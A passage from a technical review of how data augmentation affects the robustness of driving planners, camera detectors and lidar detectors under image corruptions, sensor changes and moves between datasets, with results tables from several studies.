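Training with noise across the whole image lowered the detector's AP by 16 percent on small objects and 9 percent on large ones. Small objects consist of few pixels, so a detector that ignores fine detail has little information left to detect them. Distant pedestrians would present the same problem. Adding noise only in patches avoided this loss and was equally effective on noisy images.

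Training with noise can improve accuracy in fog instead of reducing it if the training images also vary in another way. Rusak and colleagues added stylised photographs, which have altered textures but the same shapes. With noise and stylised images together, accuracy rose from 46 to 57 in fog and from 39 to 53 under low contrast, compared with 47 and 43 for stylised images alone. Using noise as the only corruption in training is still risky.

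### Blur and dimming in a driving planner

In the most direct driving test, *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) compared vision-language-action models, which use a large network trained on images and text to plan a vehicle's path from camera images. The results cover the planned path, not how many cars or pedestrians the network detected.

The main test used NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and the software calculates what would happen if the vehicle followed it. The other road users keep to their recorded movements and do not react. The planning score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100:

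PDMS = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC measures whether the plan avoids collisions that would be the vehicle's fault, and DAC measures whether it stays within the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC the time margin before a possible collision, and C comfort. All five lie between 0 and 1. A safe, comfortable plan with EP = 0.8 scores 91.7, but it would score 0 if it left the drivable area.

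Because of these zeros, a small change in the path can cause a large change in the score. Fu and colleagues found that one planner produced two plans less than a metre apart, with scores at least 50 points apart, in 143 of the 12,146 test scenes. An average loss of 2 points may therefore mean that about 2 percent of scenes fell from a good score to zero, while the rest hardly changed.

The augmentation experiment used a planner trained to imitate recorded human driving from one front-camera image, the vehicle's own motion and a navigation command. One version was trained only on clean images, and the other on equal shares of clean images, images with Gaussian blur of radius 4 pixels, and images at half brightness. The large vision-language network stayed fixed, and only the small planner that takes its output was trained.

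On clean images, the two versions scored 86.70 and 86.82, averaged over two training runs. Under blur and dimming, the version without augmentation lost an average of 2.20 points and the augmented version lost 0.38. Both corruptions had the same strength as in training, so this shows only that the planner had learned to handle them.

Fu and colleagues also tested motion blur, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise, none of which were in the planner's training data. They report the comparison for only one training run, in which augmentation reduced the average loss under these corruptions by 0.61 points. Almost all of that improvement came from motion blur. The planner therefore seems to have learned something specific to blur. If it had only learned to rely less on high frequencies, it should also have improved clearly under noise and compression.

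They then repeated the training run with only one of the two corruptions. Without blurred training images, the losses under Gaussian blur and motion blur were 1.96 and 1.08 points higher than with both corruptions. Without darkened images, the average loss under blur and dimming stayed at 0.38, but the clean score fell by 0.41. The darkened images therefore did not measurably improve robustness to blur and dimming, though they may have helped preserve the clean score.

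### Simulated weather and reinforcement learning

Planners of this kind often go through a second training stage with reinforcement learning. The planner proposes several paths for a scene, the software scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Fu and colleagues based the reward on PDMS and used only clean images. This raised the scores on clean images to 91.02 without augmentation and 91.05 with it. The table shows how many points each planner then lost under nine corruptions.

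| Corruption | In the augmentation? | Loss without augmentation | Loss with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | Yes | 4.42 | 1.40 |
| Dimming | Yes | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Motion blur | No | 2.82 | 1.25 |
| JPEG compression | No | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Gaussian noise | No | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Simulated fog | No | 2.63 | 1.99 |
| Simulated rain | No | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| Simulated snow | No | 5.30 | 5.03 |
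| Overexposure | No | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Augmentation more than halved the loss under motion blur and cut the loss in fog by a quarter, but it did not help in rain. In snow, which caused the largest loss, it recovered only 0.27 of 5.30 points. Retesting the augmented planner with different random sampling changed its average score by up to 0.13 points, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance.

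Reinforcement learning undid part of the earlier gain. The augmented planner lost an average of 0.38 points under blur and dimming before reinforcement learning and 0.84 after it. Its average loss under the three weather corruptions and overexposure rose by 0.54 points. Under blur, the planner made more progress but left less time before possible collisions and caused more collisions. Its score on blurred images still rose from 86.29 to 89.65 because reinforcement learning improved its driving overall, but its score on clean images rose more, which widened the gap between the two.

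Adding corrupted images to reinforcement learning reduced the average loss under blur and dimming by 1.11 points for a planner trained without earlier augmentation. For a planner already trained with augmentation, it more than doubled the loss on a separate set of development scenes. Fu and colleagues conclude that it is best to build robustness before reinforcement learning starts.

### Other planners and broader augmentation

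The blur and dimming recipe also helped two other planners:

- AutoVLA uses three cameras and four images from each. Its average loss under blur and dimming fell from 2.03 to 0.72 points, mainly because it handled darkened images better. Its loss under the three unseen corruptions fell from 0.85 to 0.49, and its clean score did not change significantly.
- OpenDriveVLA plans paths on nuScenes, where the score is the average distance between planned and recorded positions. Blur and dimming increased this distance by 1.0 centimetre without augmentation and 0.5 with it. The error on clean images was about 33 centimetres, so the benefit is tiny in practical terms.

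Fu and colleagues found that training a planner on more kinds of corruption helped only when they also adjusted its vision-language network, which has 8 billion parameters. They added motion blur, JPEG compression and noise to three extra rounds of training. With the network fixed, the broader mix brought no measurable robustness to stronger versions of these corruptions. When they adjusted the network too, the loss under the stronger versions was 0.46 points lower than with the network fixed.

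Broader augmentation also helped slightly in simulated weather, even though the training images contained none. Compared with blur and dimming alone, it reduced the adjusted planner's average loss under fog, rain, snow and overexposure by 0.31 points, from about 2.4. In the AutoAugment results on photographs, varied training also improved accuracy in simulated fog and snow.

A planner that made no use of its camera would lose nothing under any image corruption, so a small loss does not always mean that a planner handles degraded images well. To check for this, Fu and colleagues replaced every image with uniform grey. The planner NoRD, after imitation training, lost only 18.6 points, while AutoVLA and the augmented planner lost between 43 and 50. NoRD therefore relied heavily on its other inputs, which helps to explain why it lost only 0.30 points on average under motion blur, compression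 and noise.

### What simulated weather leaves out

Artificial corruptions allow a more exact comparison than real weather. Researchers can test the same scene with and without fog and adjust the fog's strength, so any difference in score comes from the fog. They can also find serious weaknesses with little effort. The published version of AutoVLA scored 89.5 on clean images, but only 59.2 in simulated fog and 56.9 in simulated snow. Among 11 planners that Fu and colleagues compared, simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs, so the clean score is a poor guide to which planner copes best with simulated snow.

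A good score on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet photographs with simulated fog is weak evidence about real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. In uniform fog, an object at distance d keeps about e^(−βd) of its contrast, where β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.03 per metre, a visibility of about 100 metres, a car 20 metres away keeps 55 percent of its contrast and one 80 metres away keeps only 9 percent. The photographs in these datasets come without distances, so their simulated fog cannot reproduce this pattern, and a network that does well on them could still miss distant cars in real fog.

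Yin and colleagues warn against choosing augmentations by their scores on a fixed benchmark of corruptions, since the network may become robust to those corruptions and little else. Taori and colleagues found that, for everyday photographs, such robustness often fails to carry over to natural differences. For driving planners, Fu and colleagues leave naturally degraded scenes to future work, apart from a brief check on real night scenes in which the augmented OpenDriveVLA had a lower error.

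Real weather also changes how a planner should drive. Snow on a road lengthens braking distances and makes other drivers slow down, but adding snow to a recorded image doesn't change the tyres' grip or the recorded traffic. A planner can therefore score well in simulated snow by driving at a speed that would be dangerous on real snow.

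## The same scenes seen through different sensor setups

Few pairs of real datasets differ only in their sensors, so researchers can't tell from a lower score on a new dataset what caused the loss. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) report that no public dataset records the same drives with two complete camera setups at different heights. Researchers therefore use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to repeat drives with the same streets, weather and traffic but different sensors, so that any loss comes from the sensors. The loss may be larger or smaller on real roads, because simulated images and scans are cleaner than real ones.

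### Deleting and doubling lidar points

Many automated vehicles merge the points of several lidars into one cloud, but the usual labelled segmentation datasets come from a single lidar. *From One to the Power of Many* (Uecker and Zöllner, 2024) introduces two augmentations to address this difference.

Frustum drop deletes a random wedge of the view:

1. The software chooses a random viewpoint up to 3 metres from the sensor along each axis.
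2. It picks one point of the scan at random as the centre of the wedge.
3. It draws a horizontal and a vertical limit, each between 2.5 and 90 degrees.
4. It deletes every point whose direction, seen from the viewpoint, lies within both limits of the centre.

This removes anything from a single point to half of the field of view.

Mis-calibration augmentation adds a second copy of the scan, slightly out of place. Each point p gets a twin at

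p′ = R p + t,

where R rotates the copy by up to 0.05 degrees about each axis and t shifts it by up to 5 centimetres in each direction. A stronger version allows horizontal shifts of up to 1 metre. The twin keeps the label of the original, and the scan now has twice as many points. Uecker and Zöllner apply this to at most half of the scans, so that the network still trains on ordinary ones.

A segmentation network was trained on simulated scans from one 64-channel lidar in the middle of the roof. All versions used standard flips, rotations and translations. The table gives the mIoU on the training setup and on setups with one to four 64-channel lidars at the corners of the roof.

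| Added augmentation | Training setup | One corner lidar | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 67.8 | 56.6 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Frustum drop | 75.8 | 75.9 | 60.3 | 46.4 | 40.3 |
| Mis-calibration, shifts up to 5 cm | 76.3 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| Mis-calibration, shifts up to 1 m | 74.9 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| Frustum drop and 1 m mis-calibration | 74.9 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 72.5 |

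A lidar at one corner of the roof covers less of the surroundings than one in the middle. Frustum drop imitates the resulting gaps by deleting points, and it recovered all of the lost performance. Four lidars leave few gaps but produce a far denser point cloud than anything in the training data, which deleting points doesn't prepare a network for.

Higher point density seems to explain nearly all of the drop in score with several lidars. Uecker and Zöllner tested the network trained without added augmentation on a single roof lidar with 128, 192 and 256 channels, which is two, three and four times as many as in training. It scored 57.4, 45.6 and 39.7, almost the same as with two, three and four corner lidars. Mis-calibration augmentation helps because it doubles the density, and the benefit extended to point clouds four times as dense.

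The 1-metre shift helps only when there are several lidars. It raised the score from 66.0 to 72.5 with four corner lidars but lowered it from 58.5 to 52.7 with the single 256-channel lidar. It probably helps with four because lidars at different corners hit the same car along different scan lines, which a copy shifted by 5 centimetres barely imitates. The 1-metre shift is physically wrong, since it can show one wall in two places, which well-calibrated lidars never do, but it lowered the score on the training setup by at most about a point. Uecker and Zöllner trained one network per setting, and networks that differed only in how often the 5-centimetre shift was applied scored between 75.3 and 77.6 on the training setup, so differences of 2 points may be chance.

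Adding points helped even with a coarser lidar. With the 1-metre version, the score on 32 channels rose from 46.6 to 55.5, perhaps because the network had trained on more than one density. That was still about 19 points below the score on 64 channels. Beam downsampling imitates the change to fewer channels more directly.

### A similarity score for vehicles without labels

Nobody had labelled scans from the real multi-lidar vehicle that Uecker and Zöllner wanted to test, so they couldn't calculate an mIoU. Instead they measured how much the network's internal description of a place changes when more lidars are switched on. Before assigning a class, the network computes a list of numbers for each point, called its features. Normalised feature similarity (NFS) compares these between two setups that record the same moment. The software matches each point from the new setup to the nearest point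 from the reference setup, ignores it if there is none within 1 metre, and calculates

NFS = (1/N) Σᵢ cos((fᵢ − μ)/σ, (f′ᵢ − μ)/σ).

Here N is the number of matched pairs, fᵢ and f′ᵢ are the features of the two points in a pair, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature in the reference scan. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Subtracting the mean prevents a large constant in all the features from making any two points look alike.

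In simulation, where labels exist, NFS explained 92 percent of the variation in mIoU relative to the training setup, based on a linear fit across many networks and setups. An NFS of 80 percent corresponded to about 85 percent of the original mIoU.

Uecker and Zöllner trained networks on SemanticKITTI and ran them on recordings from CoCar NextGen, a research car with four 128-channel lidars on its roof. They left out echo strength. Including it raised the score on SemanticKITTI but made the network fail on other lidars. Comparing one lidar with all four merged gave an NFS of 63.8 percent with standard augmentation, 61.9 percent with frustum drop and 80.3 percent with mis-calibration augmentation. The merged scans had up to half a million points, compared with about 64,000 in a typical training scan.

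NFS measures consistency, not accuracy, so a network that mistakes the pavement for road with one lidar and again with four still gets a high score. The line fitted in simulation doesn't help convert the 80.3 percent into an mIoU either, because the simulation used the training setup as its reference, while the real test used one of the car's own lidars. But in example scenes with four lidars, the network without the new augmentations consistently labelled road as "terrain", while the augmented one labelled the scenes much better. The real test therefore supports the claim that the augmentation makes a network less sensitive to extra lidars, but not the 34-point gain seen in simulation.

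### Fourteen camera rigs

Cameras vary even more between vehicles than lidars do, because designers have to fit them into bumpers, mirrors and windscreens. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark that renders 115 CARLA scenes through 14 rigs (the sets of cameras on vehicles). The base rig has eight cameras on an SUV, each with a 65-degree field of view. Five variants change the camera angles, the camera positions, the field of view (to 90 degrees) or the number of cameras (to six or ten). The other eight rigs include those of a sports car with four wide-angle cameras, a fire engine and a heavy lorry. *UniDrive* (2024) had earlier compared rigs of four to eight cameras in CARLA, using a single detector.

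Bader and colleagues trained four detectors on one rig at a time, tested them on the others, and expressed the loss as a share of the score on the training rig. Three of the four, BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR, lost almost all of their performance when the field of view changed. This may be because a wider view makes objects look smaller. For an image 1,280 pixels wide, widening the view from 65 to 90 degrees shortens the focal length from about 1,005 pixels to 640, so a car 20 metres away looks as small as one 31 metres away did in training. The software passes each camera's calibration to the detector, but training with only one focal length doesn't require the detector to learn how focal length affects apparent size.

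To predict which moves between rigs will be hard, Bader and colleagues define a distance between two rigs, the Rig Contrastive Distance. For every pair of cameras, one from each rig, they calculate

C = λₜ × (distance between positions) + λᵣ × (angle between orientations) + λ_f × (difference in field of view).

They match the cameras so that the total cost is as low as possible, take the mean cost C̄ of the matched pairs, and add a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras, N_A and N_B:

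rig distance = α C̄ + (1 − α) |N_A − N_B| / max(N_A, N_B).

They fitted the weights to the losses among the base rig and its variants, then checked whether the distance correctly ranked moves between the other rigs. The table gives the rank correlation (1 for a perfect order, 0 for no relation) and how it changes when one term is left out. The AP is the average over all rigs when the training and test rigs are the same.

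| Detector | AP on own rig | Rank correlation | Without field of view | Without position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 16.3 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| BEVDet | 15.5 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| PETR | 14.9 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Fast-BEV | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Bader and colleagues conclude from the fitted weights that camera position matters most, but the weights aren't comparable, because position is in metres and the other two terms are angles. Leaving out terms is the better test, and it suggests that field of view matters most for BEVFusion and BEVDet, and position for PETR. For Fast-BEV, the distance failed unless field of view was left out. Fitting the weights to all four detectors together gave correlations of 0.59 to 0.74, so a shared distance can roughly rank rigs but can't predict the size of the loss.

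In the same study, BEVFusion was also trained on a mixture of six rigs, with no more total data than for a single rig. On three unseen rigs, it scored 38, 71 and 48 percent lower than detectors trained on those rigs. The mixture transferred better than the average single rig, but worse than the best ones. Six rigs is very few training domains by the standard of the linear model. All of the detectors also had low scores to begin with, and larger networks with more data might behave differently.

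The detector's design also matters. Embacher and colleagues simulated the cameras of an SUV and those of a subcompact car, which were 50 centimetres lower and closer together. The change least affected detectors similar to BEVFormer, which use the calibration to look up where each spot on the ground appears in the images. Bader and colleagues expect BEVFormer to be more sensitive to the rig than other designs, but did not test this.

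### Varying the focal length

In *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026) resize training images to imitate other cameras. They draw a focal length f between 700 and 1,300 pixels, calculate the field of view for an image of width w, θ = 2 arctan(w / (2f)), and adjust the image to match.

Used alone, this augmentation lowered the AP of the detector MonoCoP on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty from 23.64 to 21.71. The likely cause is the ambiguity about distance that Lian and colleagues avoid by predicting Z/f. The test used KITTI's own camera, so it doesn't show whether the augmentation would help on a new camera.

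Feeding the focal length to the network as a plain number raised the AP only to 22.16. MonoIA, a method by Zhang, Kumar and Liu, raised it to 24.40, slightly above the score without augmentation. In MonoIA, a language model describes how each focal length changes the image, CLIP turns each description into a list of numbers, and the detector adds these to its image features. MonoIA was trained on focal lengths of 700, 900, 1,100 and 1,300 pixels and also did fairly well on others. Its AP was 22.65 at 1,000 pixels and 16.99 at 1,400, which is outside the training range, compared with 17.69 and 11.11 for MonoCoP.

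Mixing data from real cameras causes the same problem as mixing simulated focal lengths. Training MonoCoP on KITTI and nuScenes together lowered its AP on KITTI to 17.26, despite the extra data. Rescaling all distances to a common focal length brought it back to 23.15, and MonoIA reached 26.54 with the same two datasets. Training on varied cameras can therefore help a detector if it can distinguish between them.

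A detector that relies on the stated focal length needs that value to be accurate. When the true focal length was 750 pixels, an error of 15 pixels, or 2 percent, lowered MonoIA's AP from 24.13 to 18.98, and MonoCoP's AP fell even more.

### Varying the height and pitch

In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the detector GUP Net on CARLA images taken from the height of a normal car, then tested it with the camera 0.70 metres lower, as on a small delivery robot, and 0.76 metres higher, as on a lorry. Its average precision fell from 53.8 to 9.5 at the lower height and 7.2 at the higher one. Models trained at those heights reached 71.0 and 62.3, so the views themselves were not harder.

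Most of the error was in the distance. In the earlier example, a car 30 metres away touches the road 50 pixels below the horizon. Raising the camera by 0.76 metres moves the contact point to 75 pixels below, which at the original height meant a car 20 metres away. The car's apparent size still indicates 30 metres, so the two cues conflict, and the detector places objects 0.63 metres too near on average. With the lower camera, it places them 0.53 metres too far away on average. Replacing the predicted distances with the true ones raised the AP to 34.8 at the lower height and 39.0 at the higher one, even though the average errors look small.

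Correcting the test images is difficult because the shift depends on distance. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, objects 50 metres away move by 15 pixels and those 10 metres away by 76. Kumar and colleagues tried the method from *UniDrive*, which treats everything as 50 metres away, and AP hardly changed.

They also tested augmentation under ideal conditions, by adding CARLA images rendered from the lower camera height to the training data. The detector then worked well at the normal and lower heights but still failed at the higher one. Height augmentation therefore has to cover the heights used in deployment. This was a hard test, though, because both training heights were below the test height, and a wide range of random heights might do better.

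Kumar and colleagues' own detector, CHARM3R, uses no augmentation. It averages the distance predicted by the network with one calculated from the contact point and the known camera height, which raised the AP to 19.5 at the lower height and 27.3 at the higher one. They offer a proof that the calculated distance becomes too large when the camera rises and so offsets the error in the predicted one. But the proof drops a term about half as large as the one it keeps, and with that term included, the calculated distance is correct at every height. The measured errors do have opposite signs, probably because the network misplaces the contact point in unfamiliar views.

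The main evidence on pitch, the camera's up or down tilt, comes from *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023), which used 36 simulated camera positions to test networks that draw a top-down map of the scene. Tilting the camera by 10 degrees lowered the score of one network, Cross View Transformers, by 17 percent. This network receives the camera's position and angle as inputs, but it had learned not to use them because they never varied in training.

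Klinghoffer and colleagues then re-rendered real training images from the new camera position, using a network that estimates the distance of every pixel. In a more realistic simulator, this method recovered an average of 14.7 percent of the drop in score, so a score that had fallen from 40 to 20 would rise to about 23. Re-rendering still worked better than changing only the stated camera position and the labels.

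Embacher and colleagues use a newer rendering method, which reconstructs each drive in 3D from all of its images and needs labelled boxes to handle moving vehicles. Training on the re-rendered images improved every detector they tested and closed much of the performance gap between the SUV and the subcompact. In both studies the developer must know where the new cameras will be, so the method adapts a detector to a known setup rather than helping it generalise to unknown ones.

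Re-rendering can also supply test data. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) tests planners on nuScenes scenes re-rendered with the camera tilted, raised, lowered or moved forward. This keeps real streets and cars in the test, but rendering faults can also lower scores, so the effect of the camera change is harder to isolate than in CARLA.

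## Lidar detectors moved to other cities and other sensors

Researchers can change only the sensor in CARLA, but a move to a new country changes the streets, the cars and often the lidar together. Eskandar and colleagues ran the broadest test of augmentation in that situation, training nine lidar detectors and testing them on six pairs of source and target data that differ in sensor, place or weather. Some of these detectors are several years old, but SECOND and PV-RCNN are still widely used, according to *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (2026).

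### Six pairs of source and target

Eskandar and colleagues made two of the target datasets from KITTI by deleting every second scan line to imitate a 32-beam lidar, and three out of four lines to imitate a 16-beam one. The other pairs use real datasets, including rainy Kirkland, whose lidar has the same number of beams and vertical field of view as Waymo's. The researchers trained on a fifth of the Waymo data. The table gives the lowest and highest AP among the nine detectors, without any of the augmentations discussed below.

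| Source and target | Main change | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to KITTI with 32 lines | Sensor | 70.5–77.6 | 35.8–56.7 |
| KITTI to KITTI with 16 lines | Sensor | 44.2–56.1 | 15.1–27.2 |
| Waymo to KITTI | Place | 5.0–21.3 | 28.2–55.3 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | Sensor and place | 12.0–21.3 | 0.0–7.0 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Sensor and place | 0.0–28.5 | 0.0–26.8 |
| Waymo to Kirkland | Weather | 19.2–54.3 | 5.9–30.7 |

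When moved from Waymo to KITTI, most detectors still found pedestrians but failed on cars. On nuScenes they failed on both, and did worse on pedestrians. Statistics that Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023) collected for *MDT3D*, a method for training on several datasets, help explain these results. ONCE is a Chinese dataset recorded with a 40-beam lidar.

| Dataset | Average car (length × width × height) | Lidar points per car | Lidar points per pedestrian |
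|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 m | 253 | 155 |
| Waymo | 4.6 × 2.1 × 1.7 m | 530 | 91 |
| nuScenes | 4.6 × 2.0 × 1.7 m | 108 | 12 |
| ONCE | 4.4 × 1.8 × 1.6 m | 424 | 51 |

Suppose a detector places a box of average Waymo size exactly over an average KITTI car. The car fills 9.4 of the box's 16.4 cubic metres, so the overlap is 0.57 and the detection counts as wrong, because cars require 0.7. The same calculation for pedestrians gives 0.64, which passes because they require only 0.5. Average cars in Waymo and nuScenes overlap by 0.95, so size can't be the main problem between those two datasets. But a nuScenes pedestrian has 12 lidar points on average, compared with 91 in Waymo.

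### Beam downsampling

*LiDAR Distillation* (2022) used beam downsampling as part of a larger adaptation method, in which a network trained on dense scans teaches another to handle sparser ones. Eskandar and colleagues kept only the downsampling:

1. The software sorts the points of a training scan into scan lines, which it can recover from their vertical angles.
2. It keeps all lines with a probability of 0.5, every second line with a probability of 0.3, and every fourth line with a probability of 0.2.
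3. It deletes the points on the other lines and leaves the labelled boxes unchanged.

They compared this with ground-truth sampling and with shape augmentation, which removes parts of objects or thins out their points. The table gives the AP of PV-RCNN.

| Training | Cars, 32 lines | Pedestrians, 32 lines | Cars, 16 lines | Pedestrians, 16 lines | Cars, nuScenes | Pedestrians, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
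| Baseline | 77.6 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 27.1 | 20.4 | 5.8 |
| Ground-truth sampling | 78.0 | 47.8 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 15.9 | 5.3 |
| Shape augmentation | 78.5 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 33.7 | 20.2 | 5.7 |
| Beam downsampling | 82.7 | 61.3 | 71.6 | 51.6 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Oracle | 81.5 | 51.8 | 72.7 | 53.1 | 37.9 | 24.6 |

The baseline is labelled "No Aug", but its scores match those in the comparison of the nine detectors, which left out only ground-truth sampling. Flips and rotations may therefore have been active in every row.

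With 16 lines, beam downsampling closed 95 percent of the gap to the oracle for pedestrians. The spacing of the scan lines makes this plausible. In KITTI's lidar, they are about 14 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so about 12 of them hit a pedestrian. With a quarter of the lines, only 3 do. The baseline detector's training data contained such sparse outlines only for distant or hidden people, whereas the augmented data also contained them for people at close range.

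But Eskandar and colleagues made the 16-line test scans with the same operation they applied to a fifth of the training scans, and they say this explains the outstanding scores. The result shows what a developer can expect when the new lidar is known exactly and nothing else changes. With 32 lines, the augmented detector beat the oracle by almost 10 points on pedestrians, possibly because it had also trained on full scans, which show a person's shape more clearly.

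Moving to nuScenes was a fairer test, and here beam downsampling closed only a fifth of the gap for cars. The number of beams understates the difference between the two lidars. *SPOT* (2023), a method for pre-training lidar networks, uses a better measure, the beam density:

beam density = number of beams / vertical field of view.

Moving a detector from Waymo to nuScenes changes both the city and the lidar. Waymo's roof lidar has 64 beams over 20 vertical degrees, or 3.2 per degree, and the nuScenes lidar has 32 over 40 degrees, or 0.8 per degree. Removing half of Waymo's beams still leaves them twice as dense as those in nuScenes. Keeping every fourth beam matches the average density of nuScenes, but only within Waymo's narrower vertical field of view, because removing beams can't add the views above and below it.

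Eskandar and colleagues nevertheless found that beam downsampling was the best of the augmentations they tested for cars on nuScenes with each of the three detectors they tried. The full *LiDAR Distillation* method, which also learns from unlabelled target scans, scored less than 2 points higher than downsampling alone with either SECOND or PV-RCNN.

Ground-truth sampling lowered pedestrian scores on 16-line scans, from 16.6 to 9.7 with SECOND and from 21.7 to 19.0 with VOTR-TSD, a transformer-based detector. Eskandar and colleagues suspect overfitting to the shapes in the source data. Every pasted pedestrian comes from a 64-line scan, so pasting adds only dense outlines to the training data. Car scores rose by about 4 points, perhaps because cars are larger and more scan lines still hit them.

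Eskandar and colleagues also tried pasting objects from one dataset into scans from another, such as nuScenes cars into KITTI scans. This restored PV-RCNN's pedestrian score on 32-line scans but lowered VOTR-TSD's car score on 16-line scans from 55.6 to 35.9, so it does not help reliably.

Moving to a denser lidar was easier. All nine detectors scored higher on 64-line scans than on 16-line scans, even when trained only on 16-line scans. This may not hold for other tasks, since the segmentation network in the CARLA tests performed much worse when the point density rose.

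Changing the network also helped with sparse scans. Many detectors sort points into small boxes called voxels. If the voxels are short, a coarser lidar leaves many of them empty. Training with voxels 12.5 centimetres high instead of 6.25 raised the average AP on 16-line scans by 3 to 7 points, with no change to the training data.

### Random object scaling

Random object scaling addresses the difference in car size. Eskandar and colleagues took it from ST3D, an adaptation method. The software scales each labelled car's points and box about the box centre by a random factor, such as 0.85. A 4.6-metre car in the Waymo data then becomes 3.9 metres long, and its label remains correct. After many such changes, the detector can no longer rely on a typical size and has to estimate it from the points.

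The table gives the AP for cars after training only on Waymo cars. Most detectors of this kind predict how an object differs from a preset box, called an anchor, but CenterPoint uses no anchors.

| Detector | Waymo | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 57.4 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| SECOND with scaling | 49.0 | 41.9 | 14.1 |
| SECOND with three anchor sizes | 59.9 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| SECOND with three anchor sizes and scaling | 51.8 | 33.7 | 16.0 |
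| CenterPoint | 58.5 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| CenterPoint with scaling | 53.3 | 34.5 | 16.6 |

Scaling more than doubled the scores on KITTI and lowered all the others. Cars in Waymo and nuScenes are almost the same size, so a detector that predicts Waymo's average size is usually right in both. Scaling stops the detector from relying on that average, with no benefit in these two datasets. The loss is probably worse for cars with few lidar points, whose size is hard to measure. A developer who doesn't know where the detector will be used therefore can't tell whether scaling will help.

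Changing the anchor after training worked better on KITTI. SECOND predicts sizes relative to the anchor, so a smaller anchor shrinks every predicted box without retraining. Eskandar and colleagues searched for the best anchor one dimension at a time. In their worked example, the AP was 11.1 with an anchor of 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.56 metres. Reducing the length to 3.6 raised it to 24.6, reducing the width to 1.3 raised it to 65.0, and reducing the height to 1.5 raised it to 68.2. The largest gain came from changing the width, which is also the dimension where KITTI and Waymo cars differ most in proportion.

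For the SECOND detector in the table, the search raised the KITTI score from 16.4 to 66.8, compared with 41.9 for random scaling. But this is adaptation, because the search needs labelled target scans. Eskandar and colleagues also chose the anchor on the same scans they used for the final score, so the figure is slightly too favourable. The gain does confirm Wang and colleagues' finding, from correcting the sizes of predicted boxes, that the detector had located most of the cars. On nuScenes, where size is not the problem, the search added less than 3 points.

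### Rain in Kirkland

None of the augmentations made much difference in the rain. Without them, PV-RCNN scored 55.5 on vehicles and 22.2 on pedestrians in Kirkland. With ground-truth sampling, alone or combined with beam downsampling or shape augmentation, it scored 55.0 to 56.1 on vehicles and 21.5 to 23.9 on pedestrians. PV-RCNN had scored 25.8 on the same pedestrians in the comparison of nine detectors, and this 3.6-point difference between the two baselines is larger than any change from augmentation.

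This is expected from how the augmentations work. Kirkland's lidar resembles Waymo's, so the detector does not need to adapt to a coarser sensor. Rain removes individual returns and adds false ones, whereas beam downsampling removes whole lines at regular intervals. Ground-truth sampling adds objects recorded mostly in dry weather. Training on Waymo and Kirkland together did not help either, with scores of 54.2 and 21.3.

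The choice of detector mattered more. CenterPoint reached 30.7 on pedestrians, and a version of PV-RCNN without anchors reached 29.0.

### Learned deformations

Random scaling changes a car's size but not its shape. Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2021), in *3D-VField*, instead bend cars into shapes that a detector finds difficult:

1. The software fills a car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 vectors, 20 centimetres apart. Each vector shifts the lidar points near it.
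2. It applies these vectors to the cars in the training data and adjusts them until an already trained detector becomes less confident. It does this by minimising −Σ IoU · log(1 − s), where s is the confidence of a predicted box and IoU its overlap with the true one.
3. It lets each point move only along its laser ray, by a limited amount, and averages neighbouring vectors to keep the surface smooth.
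4. It learns six such grids for each of 12 viewing angles.
5. While a new detector trains, the software picks one car per scan and deforms it with a random grid for its viewing angle.

Lehner and colleagues trained PointPillars on KITTI and tested it on cars in KITTI and Waymo. The table gives the AP at an overlap threshold of 0.7 on KITTI and 0.5 on Waymo.

| Training on KITTI | KITTI, moderate cars | Waymo |
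|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 61.9 | 30.7 |
| Standard augmentations such as flips and rotations | 74.1 | 37.9 |
| The same with ground-truth sampling | 77.1 | 40.9 |
| The same with learned deformations | 77.1 | 44.6 |

In the second row, ordinary augmentation added 7.2 points on Waymo, which is rare direct evidence that it helps a lidar detector in another country. KITTI is small, so this fits the prediction that generic augmentation helps in new domains when data are scarce. Ground-truth sampling also helped here, but it did not help with the sparser pedestrians in Eskandar and colleagues' study.

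The learned deformations added another 3.7 points. They also raised the Waymo scores of SECOND from 42.5 to 43.5 and of Part-A², a two-stage detector, from 49.8 to 56.1. Resizing the KITTI cars to Waymo's average size, which requires knowing that size, brought PointPillars to 49.3, and combining resizing with the deformations brought it to 51.3. Under the lower overlap limit, a box of the wrong size can still count as correct, since a KITTI-sized box over an average Waymo car has an overlap of 0.57.

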